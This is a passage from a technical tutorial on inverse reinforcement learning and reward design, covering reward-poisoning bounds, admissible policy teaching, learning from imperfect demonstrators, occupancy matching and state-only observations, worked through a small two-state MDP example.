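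Discounting also limits how much reward changes can accumulate. If no reward changes by more than θ, no discounted value changes by more than θ/(1−γ), so no advantage changes by more than 2θ/(1−γ). The largest reward change must therefore be at least (1−γ)/2 times the largest positive advantage. The extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, proves a bound that includes both limits.

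For the prior (0, 4, 1, 0) with no margin, the only positive χ is 1/2, for "B switch". The lower bound is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 and the upper bound is 1/2. The smallest corrections found earlier, 1/6 in the L-infinity norm and 1/3 in the L1 norm, lie between these bounds. In simulations with four states, Rakhsha and colleagues also found that a correction could be much smaller if it could change the target's own rewards.

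Leaving those rewards unchanged helps when the agent learns by trial and error, because once it follows the target policy it no longer encounters any changed rewards, and the designer has to intervene only when it deviates. A fine that the agent never incurs likewise adds nothing to expected payments, although it counts in full toward the norm of the correction. A designer who can impose fines may therefore prefer a correction with a large norm, while one who can only pay bonuses has to cover the suboptimality gap.

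### Targets with more than one policy

A designer may want only to rule out certain actions. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, the designer specifies the permitted actions in each state and requires every nearly optimal deterministic policy to use only these in the states it visits. The designer minimises the Euclidean length of the correction minus λ times the agent's return under the original reward, where λ sets the importance of performance.

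The rewards that make a single target optimal form a convex cone, but the rewards that make at least one of several targets optimal form a union of cones, which need not be convex. Suppose the designer of the two-state MDP wants the agent never to stay in A. Two deterministic policies qualify, and their neighbouring wedges in the (p, q) plane are about 63 and 143 degrees wide. Together the wedges cover more than half the plane, so averaging a reward from each can make staying in A optimal.

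With two policies, the designer can solve a separate problem for each and keep the better answer. In larger MDPs, the number of admissible policies can grow exponentially. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of √((|S||A|)^(1−p)), for any constant p between 0 and 1. This holds even if λ is zero, so the difficulty comes from choosing which admissible policy to aim for.

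The problem is easy if actions don't affect transitions, since the designer can treat each state separately. The solution raises the reward of the best permitted action and lowers any alternatives with higher rewards to a common level. Suppose a single state has three actions with rewards 6, 5 and 2, only the third is permitted, and the margin is 1. The smallest correction changes the rewards to 4, 4 and 5.

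For general MDPs, the paper uses a local search that starts from the best admissible policy and looks for policies that can be induced with a smaller change to the reward. In one simulation, the agent likes walking on grass that the designer wants to protect. The best admissible policy takes another route to the agent's original goal, but the policy found by the search leads the agent to a different goal. This lowers the combined objective from 9.46 to 7.92 because the smaller correction more than offsets the lower return. The designer's choice of goal here depends on how much correction it requires, so an observer shouldn't assume that the corrected reward shows what the designer values.

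### When no correction works

The guarantee that a correction exists depends on being able to change each reward separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state-action pair. A designer who changes the weight on a feature changes the rewards of all the pairs that share it.

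Suppose there is one state and three actions with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). The third action's reward is always the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can make it strictly best. If each action had its own feature, the designer could make the third action strictly best by lowering the other two rewards.

For problems with a fixed number of steps, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a convex program that determines whether a correction is possible. It finds weights that maximise the smallest gap in action value between the target's action and any alternative, over all states the target visits. The weights are bounded in size and must leave the rewards of the target's own actions unchanged. The designer can induce the target with total changes that grow more slowly than the number of episodes if and only if this maximised gap is positive.

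The bound on the size of reward changes can make a correction impossible, even in a finite MDP where every state-action pair has its own feature. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover an earlier result that a correction is possible only if the permitted change to each reward exceeds a threshold. If their program yields no positive gap, getting some standard learning algorithms to adopt the target policy requires total reward changes that grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

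## Estimated occupancies and imperfect demonstrators

So far we have assumed that the expert's occupancy measure is known exactly and that the expert behaves optimally. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the occupancy measure from a limited number of recordings, often of people who make mistakes. Both problems call for some slack in the optimality conditions, which means we can no longer ignore the scale of the reward.

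### Estimating the occupancy measure

Suppose we have N recorded trajectories of H steps each. The usual estimate counts how often each state-action pair occurs at each step and discounts the counts:

d̂(s,a) = (1−γ)/N × Σ_n Σ_{t<H} γ^t × [1 if trajectory n is at (s,a) at time t, and 0 otherwise].

The entries of the estimated occupancy measure sum to 1 − γ^H instead of 1, because the recordings stop after H steps. With γ = 0.95, recordings of 20 steps miss 36% of the total, and recordings must have at least 104 steps to miss less than 0.5%.

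Stopping early also breaks the flow constraints. The last recorded step sends the agent to a state where the recording shows no further action. If d_H is the average estimate over many samples and μ_H the distribution of states after H steps, the terms in between cancel and leave

M d_H = (1−γ)(μ0 − γ^H μ_H).

Sampling adds further errors, since the observed starting states and transitions rarely occur in exactly the proportions that μ0 and P give. If six of ten three-step recordings of the expert in the running example start in A, the estimate is d̂ = (0, 0.3, 0.575, 0). The left sides of the flow constraints are then 0.3 for A and 0.1375 for B, when both should be 0.25.

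As a result, shaping no longer cancels. Adding M^T η to the reward and η to the value vector changes the estimated duality gap, (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d̂, by η·[(1−γ)μ0 − M d̂]. In the example, each unit of η(A) lowers the gap by 0.05. Under the reward (1, 0, 0, 0), the expert's return is 3/4 below the best possible. Adding 15 times the shaping vector for A gives the reward (8.5, 15, 0, −7.5) and an estimated gap of zero. The gap form accepts this reward, although the expert's return is still 3/4 below the best possible.

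An analyst who knows the transitions can avoid the problem by dividing d̂ by its state totals to get a policy and then computing that policy's occupancy measure. Here this recovers d_E exactly. Otherwise, the analyst has to limit the size of the rewards or values.

### One recorded slip

Suppose the expert means to switch in A but stays by mistake on 1% of its visits. The occupancy of "A stay" is then about 0.0025. Under the support form, staying counts as a deliberate choice, so the two actions must tie, and the test rejects (0, 0, 1, 0). With no slack, the gap form rejects it too, because the two tests are equivalent for an exact occupancy measure.

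The tests require different amounts of slack. In the test on individual actions, we must let each used action fall short of the best by 1/2, the full loss from staying in A, however rare the slip is. If we allow slack in the duality gap instead, 0.0025 × 1/2 ≈ 0.0013 is enough, and the required slack shrinks as the slip becomes rarer.

Because the relaxed gap form weights losses by how often each state is visited, it only weakly constrains losses in rare states. A slack of 0.0013, for example, allows a loss of 1.3 per visit in a state with 0.1% of the occupancy. The support form can also be too lenient. If a short recording misses an action that the expert sometimes takes, the test imposes an inequality where there should be an equality.

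### The relaxed set and the scale of the reward

We can relax the gap form by accepting any reward r for which some v satisfies

M^T v ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_E ≤ ε.

For any d_E in Φ, these are exactly the rewards under which the expert's suboptimality gap is at most ε. If such a v exists, then by weak duality every policy's return is at most (1−γ)μ0·v, which is at most r·d_E + ε. Conversely, if the gap is at most ε, the optimal value function v* satisfies both conditions. The conditions are still linear in r and v.

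Multiplying a reward by a positive number can now change whether it satisfies the bound, though it made no difference under exact optimality. If the expert's gap under r is g > 0, its gap under (ε/g)r is ε, so every reward passes once we shrink it enough. For example, with ε = 0.1, the reward (1, 0, 0, 0) fails but (2/15, 0, 0, 0) passes. The bound is therefore informative only once we fix the scale of the reward.

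Kim and colleagues require a reward's entries to be nonnegative and sum to 1, so we can't shrink a reward directly, but adding a constant to every entry and renormalising has the same effect. If we add 1.625 to every entry of (1, 0, 0, 0) and divide by 7.5, we get about (0.35, 0.217, 0.217, 0.217). The new reward ranks policies exactly as before, and the expert's gap is now 0.1. For any positive ε, the relaxed set contains a diluted version of every reward, so the constraint limits the size of the expert's gap but doesn't exclude any possible ranking of policies.

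Knowing how much demonstrators' returns differ can rule out diluted rewards. If we know that demonstrator i's return exceeds demonstrator j's by at least some margin, we can add the constraint r·(d_i − d_j) ≥ margin, which is also linear. Kim and colleagues show that these margins add up along a chain of comparisons, giving a lower bound on the difference between the best and worst policies' returns.

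### Working from trajectories alone

We cannot write down M without the transition probabilities. In 2024, Kim, Zhang and colleagues gave a linear program that needs only recorded trajectories and the starting distribution (*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*). For each state-action pair, they multiply the reward and the column of M by the expert's occupancy d_E(s,a). They describe any other policy, with occupancy d, by the ratio w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_E(s,a). The scaled matrix contains only discounted frequencies of states, actions and next states, which we can estimate by counting.

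The expert's estimated frequencies may violate the flow constraints, so the program allows a total violation of up to ε_x. In the dual, this allowance adds a penalty of ε_x times the largest absolute entry of v. The earlier trick of using 15 times a shaping vector no longer works, because the penalty for large values exceeds the gain from them. The program accepts rewards between −1 and 1 for which the duality gap, including this penalty, is at most ε_g.

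The guarantee assumes independent trajectories from the expert and compares the expert only with policies that visit no pair more than B times as often as it does. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the expert's return under an accepted reward is within

ε_g + (1+B)γ^H + (1−γ^H)√(2 log(1/δ)/N) + B(1−γ^H)√(2|S||A| log(2/δ)/N)

of any such policy's return. More trajectories reduce only the last two terms.

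The guarantee also requires that the competing policies use only the expert's own actions. Kim and colleagues set the ratio to zero wherever the expert's occupancy is zero, so policies with entirely different actions can meet the limit B, but the scaled constraints don't cover anything those policies do on unrecorded pairs. Suppose the reward in the running example is −1 for the expert's two actions and 0 for the others. This reward is constant on the recorded pairs, so with enough data and a small ε_g the program accepts it. The expert's return is −1, though, while an agent that always takes the opposite actions gets 0. If the expert is deterministic and visits every state, its own policy is the only one that meets the condition.

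They choose the accepted reward that maximises the expert's lead over a weak policy, such as one that acts at random. Doing so would avoid this bad reward. They tested the method on random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, with 200 runs for each sample size. The optimal behaviour under the learned reward was generally closer to the true optimum than the behaviour from a maximum-likelihood method, and it improved further when they added comparisons between trajectories as linear constraints. The guarantee can't explain this success, because with 20-step recordings and γ = 0.95 its truncation term alone is at least 0.72, while the true rewards differed by only 0.1.

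### Combining imperfect demonstrators

A mediocre demonstrator can add information even when we already have an optimal expert. Poiani and colleagues study this case and find that suboptimal experts can shrink the feasible set significantly. The occupancy form shows why. An optimal expert sets no upper limit on the penalties λ for its unused actions, but if another demonstrator with occupancy measure d_k falls short by at most ε_k, then

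Σ λ(s,a) d_k(s,a) ≤ ε_k.

In the running example, a demonstrator who always stays has an occupancy of 1/2 on "A stay". If it loses at most 0.1, the penalty on that action is at most 0.2. A bound on the demonstrator's loss therefore limits the penalty on each mistaken action it takes.

In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. Each of K demonstrators comes with a declared bound ε_k on its suboptimality, and a reward must satisfy all K bounds. The same v can serve for every demonstrator, because the best attainable return depends only on the reward. The joint set is therefore

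M^T v ≥ r and (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k,

with the entries of r nonnegative and summing to 1. Each new demonstrator adds one inequality, so the set can never grow.

It shrinks strictly if and only if the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than its largest gap under any reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. Let Z be the set of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α the new demonstrator's occupancy outside Z. The set shrinks if

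ε_new < α/|Z|.

The reward equal to 1/|Z| on every pair in Z and 0 elsewhere shows why. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the new one falls short of the optimum by α/|Z|, so its bound excludes that reward.

Kim and colleagues compare the joint set with the set of rewards under which the unseen optimal policy, with occupancy d*, is optimal. They measure the mismatch by the largest gap that d* has under any reward in the joint set. They assume that the declared bounds hold for every reward they want to recover. Their first recovery theorem bounds the mismatch by ‖d − d*‖_1 + ε, where d and ε can be any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies and bounds.

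This bound can be far from tight. Suppose the optimal policy is to switch in A and stay in B, and the only demonstrator stays in A half the time, with d = (1/6, 1/6, 2/3, 0) and a true gap of 1/12. The theorem bounds the optimal policy's gap by 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. But the demonstrator's occupancy is a weighted average of the occupancies of always staying (weight 1/3) and the optimal policy (weight 2/3), so its gap is the same weighted average of their gaps. Neither gap can be negative, so the optimal policy's gap is at most (1/12) ÷ (2/3) = 1/8. The reward (5/12, 0, 1/3, 1/4) attains this limit.

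The second theorem can apply even when no demonstrator is close to optimal. Take a bad reward r̃, under which d* is suboptimal by more than δ. Suppose there is a good reward r', under which d* is optimal, and a demonstrator k whose gap under r' lies between ε_k − δ and its bound ε_k. Suppose also that d* leads this demonstrator by more under r̃ than under r'. The demonstrator's gap under r̃ is then the sum of three terms: the gap of d* under r̃ (more than δ), the increase in the lead (positive), and the demonstrator's gap under r' (at least ε_k − δ). This sum exceeds ε_k, which rules out r̃. If every bad reward can be ruled out in this way, the mismatch is at most δ.

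Because rewards can be diluted, δ has a lower limit. If the smallest declared bound is ε_min, we can mix any reward with the uniform one in the proportion ε_min to 1 − ε_min, and every demonstrator will satisfy its bound. The mismatch δ is therefore at least ε_min times the largest gap d* has under any normalised reward. Exact recovery requires a demonstrator with a bound of zero, which means an optimal one, and Kim and colleagues' example of exact recovery includes one.

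Having someone demonstrate each correct action isn't enough either. For example, one demonstrator might always stay, which is right in B, and another always switch, which is right in A. Under the true reward (0, 0, 1, 0), their gaps are 1/4 and 3/4. Even with these exact bounds, the joint set contains (1, 0, 0, 0), under which the best policy takes the wrong action in both states. The second demonstrator's bound excludes nothing, because that demonstrator's gap can't exceed 3/4 under any normalised reward. Maximising the demonstrators' average lead over a random policy also doesn't help, because their average occupancy measure equals that of the random policy.

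### The grid-world and language-model tests

Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which models each demonstrator as an entropy-regularised agent and picks the reward that makes the recordings most likely. Because maximum-entropy IRL fits all the data together, bad demonstrators can outweigh good ones. In one of their examples, a good demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two actions and many bad ones always take the worse. A bound of 1 on the bad demonstrators has no effect on the joint set, but with enough bad demonstrators, maximum-entropy IRL will pick a reward that favours the worse action. This assumes that maximum-entropy IRL gives bad demonstrators a fixed positive weight.

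The main test was a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each move an agent from an entrance to an exit. In one version, demonstrator k knew the correct action at the first k portals, so later demonstrators were better. In the other, demonstrator k knew only portal k, so adding demonstrators increased coverage but not quality. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The score was the optimal policy's suboptimality gap under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

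| Demonstrators | Method | Gap with 1 demonstrator | Gap with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and coverage grow | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Quality and coverage grow | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Only coverage grows | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Only coverage grows | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The difference is large, and the second version fits the idea that partial experts can complement each other. But the score is lenient, because a uniform reward would get a perfect score of zero. The score also resembles what the method constrains, since the method keeps every demonstrator's gap within its bound and the maximum-entropy method has no such limit.

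For the language-model test, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to evaluate solutions to arithmetic problems that needed up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the rest. The score in this test was instead based on rankings: how often the model ranked a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. It rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 0.323, worse than guessing. This is better evidence that the method can learn from partial experts, although real demonstrators rarely mark what they don't know with a placeholder.

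### How much the declared bounds matter

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst may not know the bounds the method depends on. They set the bound to 0.1 for every demonstrator in both tests and reported no other values. At 0.1, their simple condition for strict shrinkage can't hold once earlier demonstrators have visited ten state-action pairs, because α is at most 1. The grid has 400 cells, so if the set kept shrinking there, the exact condition must have held.

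The two-state MDP shows what a wrong bound can do. Suppose again that the demonstrator stays in A half the time and always stays in B, and that we choose the reward that maximises its lead over the random policy. With a bound of zero, we get (1/3, 0, 2/3, 0), which makes staying in A and leaving it equally good. With a bound ε between 0 and 1/12, we get ((1 − 12ε)/3, 0, (2 + 12ε)/3, 0), and with a larger bound, (0, 0, 1, 0). Every positive bound leads to a reward that corrects the mistake, even a bound below the demonstrator's true gap of 1/12. Such a bound excludes the true reward but still allows a mixture of it and the zero-bound reward.

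A large bound does more harm if the demonstrator always stays and is right to do so. With a bound of zero, the rule assigns between 1/3 and 2/3 of the total reward to "A stay" and the rest to "B stay", which makes staying optimal. With a bound of 1/4 or more, it may return (1, 0, 0, 0), under which an agent in B should leave. If no bound binds, the program rewards the state-action pair where the demonstrators' occupancy most exceeds the baseline.

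Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild bounds and lowering them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on held-out data. Without further constraints, the finite program remains feasible even with bounds of zero, because the uniform reward satisfies them, so the analyst has to use held-out data to tell whether the bounds are too low.

### Occupancy matching

Instead of declaring a bound, we can look for the reward under which the recorded behaviour comes closest to optimal:

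min over r in R of max over d in Φ of r·(d − d̂),

where R is a bounded, convex class of rewards. The inner maximum is the demonstrator's estimated suboptimality gap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in their 2023 paper that swapping the minimum and maximum turns this into a search for a policy:

min over d in Φ of max over r in R of r·(d̂ − d).

The two values differ only in sign. The inner maximum now measures how far a policy falls short of the recorded behaviour under the least favourable reward. If R contains all rewards between −1 and 1, this maximum is the L1 distance between occupancy measures. If rewards are weighted sums of features whose absolute weights add up to at most 1, the maximum is the largest absolute difference in any feature's discounted total. The bound on the reward therefore determines what the learner has to match and how closely. With no bound, the learner has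 to match d̂ exactly, which is impossible when d̂ violates the flow constraints.

Matching a noisy estimate can change the policy. For d̂ = (0, 0.3, 0.575, 0), one of the closest occupancy measures in the L1 norm is (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Its agent leaves B on one visit in seven, which the expert never did. The recordings started in A too often, and the program fits the extra visits to A by sending the agent back there. In all the other closest occupancy measures, the agent also sometimes leaves B.

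Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the number of trajectories needed when rewards are weighted sums of k features of absolute size at most R_f. To come within ε of the expert's return under its own reward, including any regulariser, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N = (32 R_f²/ε²) log(2k/δ) trajectories of length T = log(ε/(8R_f))/log γ,

both rounded up. The reasoning is that if the estimate gets every feature total right to within e, the matching policy loses at most 2e. For 20 states and 4 actions, with one feature per pair, R_f = 1, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 25,827 trajectories of length 86. Ten times as many features would need only about 29% more trajectories.

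The bound applies to behaviour and doesn't guarantee that the recovered reward is close to the true one. It also holds only if the regulariser is strictly convex or the policy used is the one that solves the matching problem, because otherwise the inverse problem may return the zero reward.

A class of rewards that isn't symmetric can lead to a policy better than the demonstrator's. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, assume that the true reward is an unknown weighted average of known rewards r_1, …, r_k. Their program is

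maximise b subject to r_i·d − r_i·d̂ ≥ b for every i, M d = (1−γ)μ0 and d ≥ 0.

The resulting policy beats the demonstrator by at least b under every weighting, up to estimation error. Suppose the demonstrator always stays, and the known rewards are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Switching in A and staying in B gains 1/4 under each, so b = 1/4. The dual variables of the first k constraints give the weights of a reward under which the demonstrator's gap is smallest. In this example, any weighting that puts at least 1/4 on (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the smallest gap. No policy can gain under both a reward and its negative, so adding the negative of each known reward reduces the program to matching. In Syed and colleagues' experiments, solving this program was up to 100 times faster than an earlier method that planned repeatedly under changing weights.

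### Adding a prior reward

A prior reward r0 can fix the scale and guide the choice of reward at once. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, work with costs, but in terms of rewards their program is

minimise α Σ (r(s,a) − r0(s,a))² + (1−γ)μ0·v − r·d_E subject to M^T v ≥ r,

with every reward between −1 and 1. The weight α sets how much we trust the prior relative to the demonstrator. Shrinking the reward no longer comes free, because it moves the reward away from r0. They motivate the program by saying that exact optimality conditions have no solution for a suboptimal expert. That is wrong for the costs they allow, which include zero, but an exact fit can certainly be uninformative.

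With the prior (1, 0, 0, 0) and a demonstrator who switches in A and stays in B, the program gives:

| α | Reward | Optimal policy | Demonstrator's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0) | The demonstrator's, tied with always staying | 0 |
| 0.45 | (0.44, 0.28, 0.28, 0) | Always stay | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.06, 0.19, −0.06) | Stay in A, switch in B | 0.44 |

For any α up to 3/8, the demonstrator is exactly optimal. For α of 5/4 or more, the policy that was best under the prior remains best. Between these values, the optimal policy can be one that is neither the demonstrator's nor the best under the prior.

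Junca and Leiva tested the method on a shop that restocks one product. The true costs were 3 per unit ordered and 0.5 per unit held, and the selling price was 15. The demonstrator acted as if these were 5, 8 and 15, and so kept too little stock. With a prior of 4, 2 and 14, and α = 0.1, the method recovered 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1. Its policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels. The recovered holding cost is further from the truth than the prior's, because the demonstrator's behaviour raised it, and the selling price hardly moved from the prior. Much of the good result may therefore come from the prior. With the true costs as the prior, increasing α brought the learned costs closer to the truth, as expected. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α when nobody knows whether the prior or the demonstrator is more reliable.

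## Observing states without actions

The estimates in the previous section used the expert's action in each state, which many recordings lack. In *LobsDICE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot whose joint angles an observer may see, but not the torques that moved the joints. If the reward depends only on the state, the analyst does not need the actions. If it also depends on the action, the set of rewards that fit may no longer be convex, and finding the best one may no longer be a linear program.

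### The projected polytope

The state occupancy σ(s) = Σ_a d(s,a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s. Adding up over actions is a linear operation, so it turns the occupancy polytope Φ into another polytope,

Φ_S = { σ : σ(s) = Σ_a d(s,a) for every s, for some d in Φ }.

Several occupancy measures can have the same state occupancy. We write D(σ) for the set of all d in Φ whose sum over actions is σ, and call its members compatible with σ.

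In the two-state MDP, let x and y again be the occupancies of "A switch" and "B switch". Then σ(A) = 1/2 − x + y, and the kite collapses onto a line segment from (1/4, 3/4) to (3/4, 1/4). Each end of the segment has only one compatible occupancy measure. At (1/4, 3/4) it is that of the expert who switches in A and stays in B, so here the states alone reveal the actions. The midpoint (1/2, 1/2) is compatible with every point on the kite's axis of symmetry,

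d = (1/2 − x, x, 1/2 − x, x), with x between 0 and 1/2.

Along this axis, the agent switches with the same probability, 2x, in both states. It always stays at one end and always switches at the other.

Observing only states loses more information in larger MDPs. With 20 states and 4 actions, Φ has 60 dimensions if the process can start in any state, but a state occupancy has only 19 free entries, since its 20 entries must sum to 1. If the expert uses every action in every state, the occupancy measures compatible with the observed state occupancy form a set of at least 41 dimensions.

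### Rewards that depend only on the state

If r(s,a) = R(s) for every action, then r·d = R·σ, and planning means maximising R·σ over Φ_S. IRL is again an inverse linear program, now over the projected polytope. Substituting into the gap form, we find that R makes the expert optimal if and only if some v satisfies

v(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') for every s and a,

(1−γ) μ0·v = R·σ_E,

where σ_E is the expert's state occupancy. These conditions are linear in R and v, and d_E doesn't appear in them.

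It therefore does not matter which compatible occupancy measure the expert had. If d_1 and d_2 are both in D(σ_E), both have the return R·σ_E, so under any given R either both are optimal or neither is. If they are optimal, the same v proves it for both, and by complementary slackness every action that any compatible behaviour uses has advantage zero, even if the expert never took it. A full record of the expert's actions would not rule out any more state rewards.

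For σ_E = (1/2, 1/2), the second condition reads

(1/4)[v(A) + v(B)] = (1/2)[R(A) + R(B)].

The constraints for staying require v(A) ≥ 2R(A) and v(B) ≥ 2R(B), so the equation can hold only if both are equalities. The constraint for switching in A then becomes 2R(A) ≥ R(A) + R(B), or R(A) ≥ R(B), and the one for switching in B gives R(B) ≥ R(A). Hence R(A) = R(B). The same is true of any state occupancy strictly between the two ends of the segment. At the end (1/4, 3/4), the conditions reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A), as we found earlier from the expert's full policy.

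An entropy bonus makes the return depend on the actions, but an analyst who knows that the expert has this bonus can infer its policy in the states it visits. If the reward depends only on the state, all policies with the observed state occupancy σ_E earn the same reward, R·σ_E. The expert must therefore choose the one with the most entropy, which is unique in the visited states. For example, an entropy-regularised agent with state occupancy (1/2, 1/2) must switch with probability 1/2 in both states.

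### Rewards that depend on the action

With state-action rewards, compatible behaviours can have different returns, and we have to say which of them a reward should explain. Recall that the rewards that make d optimal form the normal cone N(d). We can ask for either of two things:

- At least one compatible behaviour is optimal. The fitting rewards are the union of the cones N(d) over all d in D(σ_E).
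- All compatible behaviours are optimal. The fitting rewards are the intersection of these cones.

The expert's own reward always belongs to the union, because the expert's behaviour is compatible with the record, but it may not belong to the intersection, which contains only rewards that explain every compatible behaviour.

We can describe the whole intersection with one linear program, using the support form of a single d. A mixture of compatible behaviours is also compatible, so some d in D(σ_E) uses every action that any of them uses. Each additional action replaces an inequality with an equality, so the cone of this d lies inside all the others and is therefore the intersection. For σ_E = (1/2, 1/2), we can take d = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which uses all four state-action pairs, so only shaping rewards remain.

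The union for (1/2, 1/2) is much larger. It consists of the cone for always staying and the cone for always switching, because the mixtures between them fit only shaping rewards, which both cones already contain. In the (p, q) plane these are wedges of 90 and about 143 degrees, with the wedges of the other two deterministic policies between them. The union is not convex, as three rewards show:

| Reward | Always stay | Always switch | Switch in A, stay in B | Stay in A, switch in B |
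|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −2, 2, 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Midpoint: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

The last four columns give normalised returns. Always staying is tied for optimal under the reward in the top row, and always switching is optimal under the reward in the middle row, so both rewards fit the record. Under their midpoint, the only optimal policy is to switch in A and stay in B, which has state occupancy (1/4, 3/4), so the midpoint doesn't fit. This rules out choosing a reward by averaging those that fit, which was sensible when the actions were known.

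The union is also sensitive to small errors in σ_E. Suppose the recorded occupancy is (0.49, 0.51) instead of (1/2, 1/2). No deterministic policy has this state occupancy, so the agent must randomise in at least one state. The two extreme compatible behaviours are to mix in A while always staying in B, and to mix in B while always switching in A. Each requires a tie between actions, so the union shrinks from more than half of the plane to two rays, the edges of the wedge for switching in A and staying in B. The analyst can avoid this by accepting any state occupancy within a tolerance of the recorded one.

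### Partial inverse optimisation

To find the fitting reward closest to a prior r0, we have to choose the expert's hidden behaviour along with the reward:

minimise ‖r − r0‖ over r, v and d

subject to M^T v ≥ r, M d = (1−γ)μ0, d ≥ 0, Σ_a d(s,a) = σ_E(s) for every s, and (1−γ)μ0·v = r·d.

The last condition was linear when d was known. Now r and d are both unknown, and their product makes the problem bilinear, that is, linear in either one only when the other is fixed.

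Chan and colleagues use the term partial inverse optimisation for problems of this kind, where the observer knows only some of the decision variables, as when sensors measure the flow on only some roads of a network. We can put the state occupancies in this form by adding a variable σ(s) for each state, with its coefficient in the objective fixed at zero. Chan and colleagues write the bilinear condition as complementary slackness and note that one can turn it into a mixed-integer linear program. In an MDP, the integer part is a yes-or-no choice for each state-action pair, since either its occupancy or its advantage must be zero.

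Buchheim and Duer study how hard it is to decide whether any permitted objective makes some point of a target set optimal. If every reward is permitted, the answer is always yes, because the zero reward makes every feasible point optimal. The question is nontrivial if the reward must lie within a given L1 or L-infinity distance of the prior, which linear inequalities can express. Their results concern general linear programs, and only some apply to state occupancies.

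| Result for general linear programs | Does it apply here? |
|---|---|
| With a single target point and a program in standard form (equations and nonnegative variables), the problem is tractable | Yes, if only one occupancy measure is compatible with σ_E |
| With a target set defined by linear inequalities, the problem is in NP | Yes, including when the analyst allows a tolerance around σ_E |
| With ℓ unknown variables and a program in standard form, 2^ℓ linear programs are enough | Yes, but this is practical only if few pairs are hidden |
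| The problem can be NP-hard if the right-hand side of the constraints may vary | No, because μ0 is known |
| The problem can be NP-hard even if only the objective may vary | Not shown for occupancy programs |

Being in NP means that a yes answer has a short proof. Here the proof is a list of state-action pairs with zero occupancy, which we can check with a linear program. The bound of 2^ℓ comes from trying every such list. If the record lacks the actions in 3 of 20 states, with 4 actions each, there are 12 hidden pairs and 4,096 linear programs to solve. If it lacks the actions in all 20 states, the number of linear programs rises to 2^80.

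The proof behind the last row of the table encodes 3-SAT by letting one parameter raise one coefficient while lowering another, and its constraints are not flow constraints. It therefore does not apply to MDPs whose rewards can be changed entry by entry. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* proves a hardness result for MDPs, but the target there is a set of permitted actions, not a state occupancy. Neither result establishes how hard the problem is when the analyst knows every state occupancy but none of the actions.

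The pessimistic version of the problem requires every optimal solution to lie in the target set, whereas the intersection of cones requires every point of the target set to be optimal. For σ_E = (1/2, 1/2), no reward satisfies both requirements. The reward (0, 2, 0, 0) satisfies the pessimistic requirement because always switching is the only optimum, but it is not in the intersection because always staying does worse. The zero reward is in the intersection but fails the pessimistic requirement because it also makes the policies with other state occupancies optimal.

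### Completing the record first

A natural shortcut is to guess the unobserved actions before correcting the reward. Among the behaviours compatible with the observed states, we pick the one with the highest return under the prior reward, then find the smallest correction to that reward that makes the chosen behaviour optimal.

Ley and Merkert (2024), in *Solution methods for partial inverse combinatorial optimization problems*, show when this works for routes through a network. The observer knows some of the arcs on a traveller's route and wants the smallest change in arc costs, measured in the L1 norm, that makes some route containing those arcs a shortest route. If the network has no cycles and costs can change freely, the shortcut gives the right answer. With one known arc, we find the shortest route that uses it, then lower the arc's cost by the difference between that route's length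 and the length of the shortest route overall.

If costs may only rise, the problem becomes NP-complete, even with one known arc. In one of Ley and Merkert's examples, the shortest completion of the route requires a total cost increase of 19, while a longer completion requires only 11. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete in networks with cycles, but that proof assumes that routes never visit a place twice, and agents in an MDP can revisit states.

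With discounting, the shortcut can fail even if rewards can change freely. Suppose the prior is (0.2, 1, 1, 0) and σ_E = (1/2, 1/2). Always staying returns 0.6 and always switching returns 0.5, so the shortcut picks always staying. Making it optimal requires raising the reward for "A stay" by 0.8, whereas lowering the reward for "B stay" by 2/3 is enough to make always switching optimal. The behaviour with the higher return needs the larger correction, because return alone doesn't determine a correction's size. In this small example, we can solve both problems and keep the smaller correction. In general, we would have to solve one problem for every vertex of D(σ_E), and there can be exponentially many.

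### What consecutive states add

A video shows the order in which states occur as well as how often. The matching quantity is the state-pair occupancy,

τ(s,s') = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, s_{t+1} = s') = Σ_a d(s,a) P(s'|s,a).

Pairs of consecutive states distinguish the two policies that state occupancies could not tell apart. An agent that always stays produces only the pairs (A, A) and (B, B), and one that always switches produces only (A, B) and (B, A).

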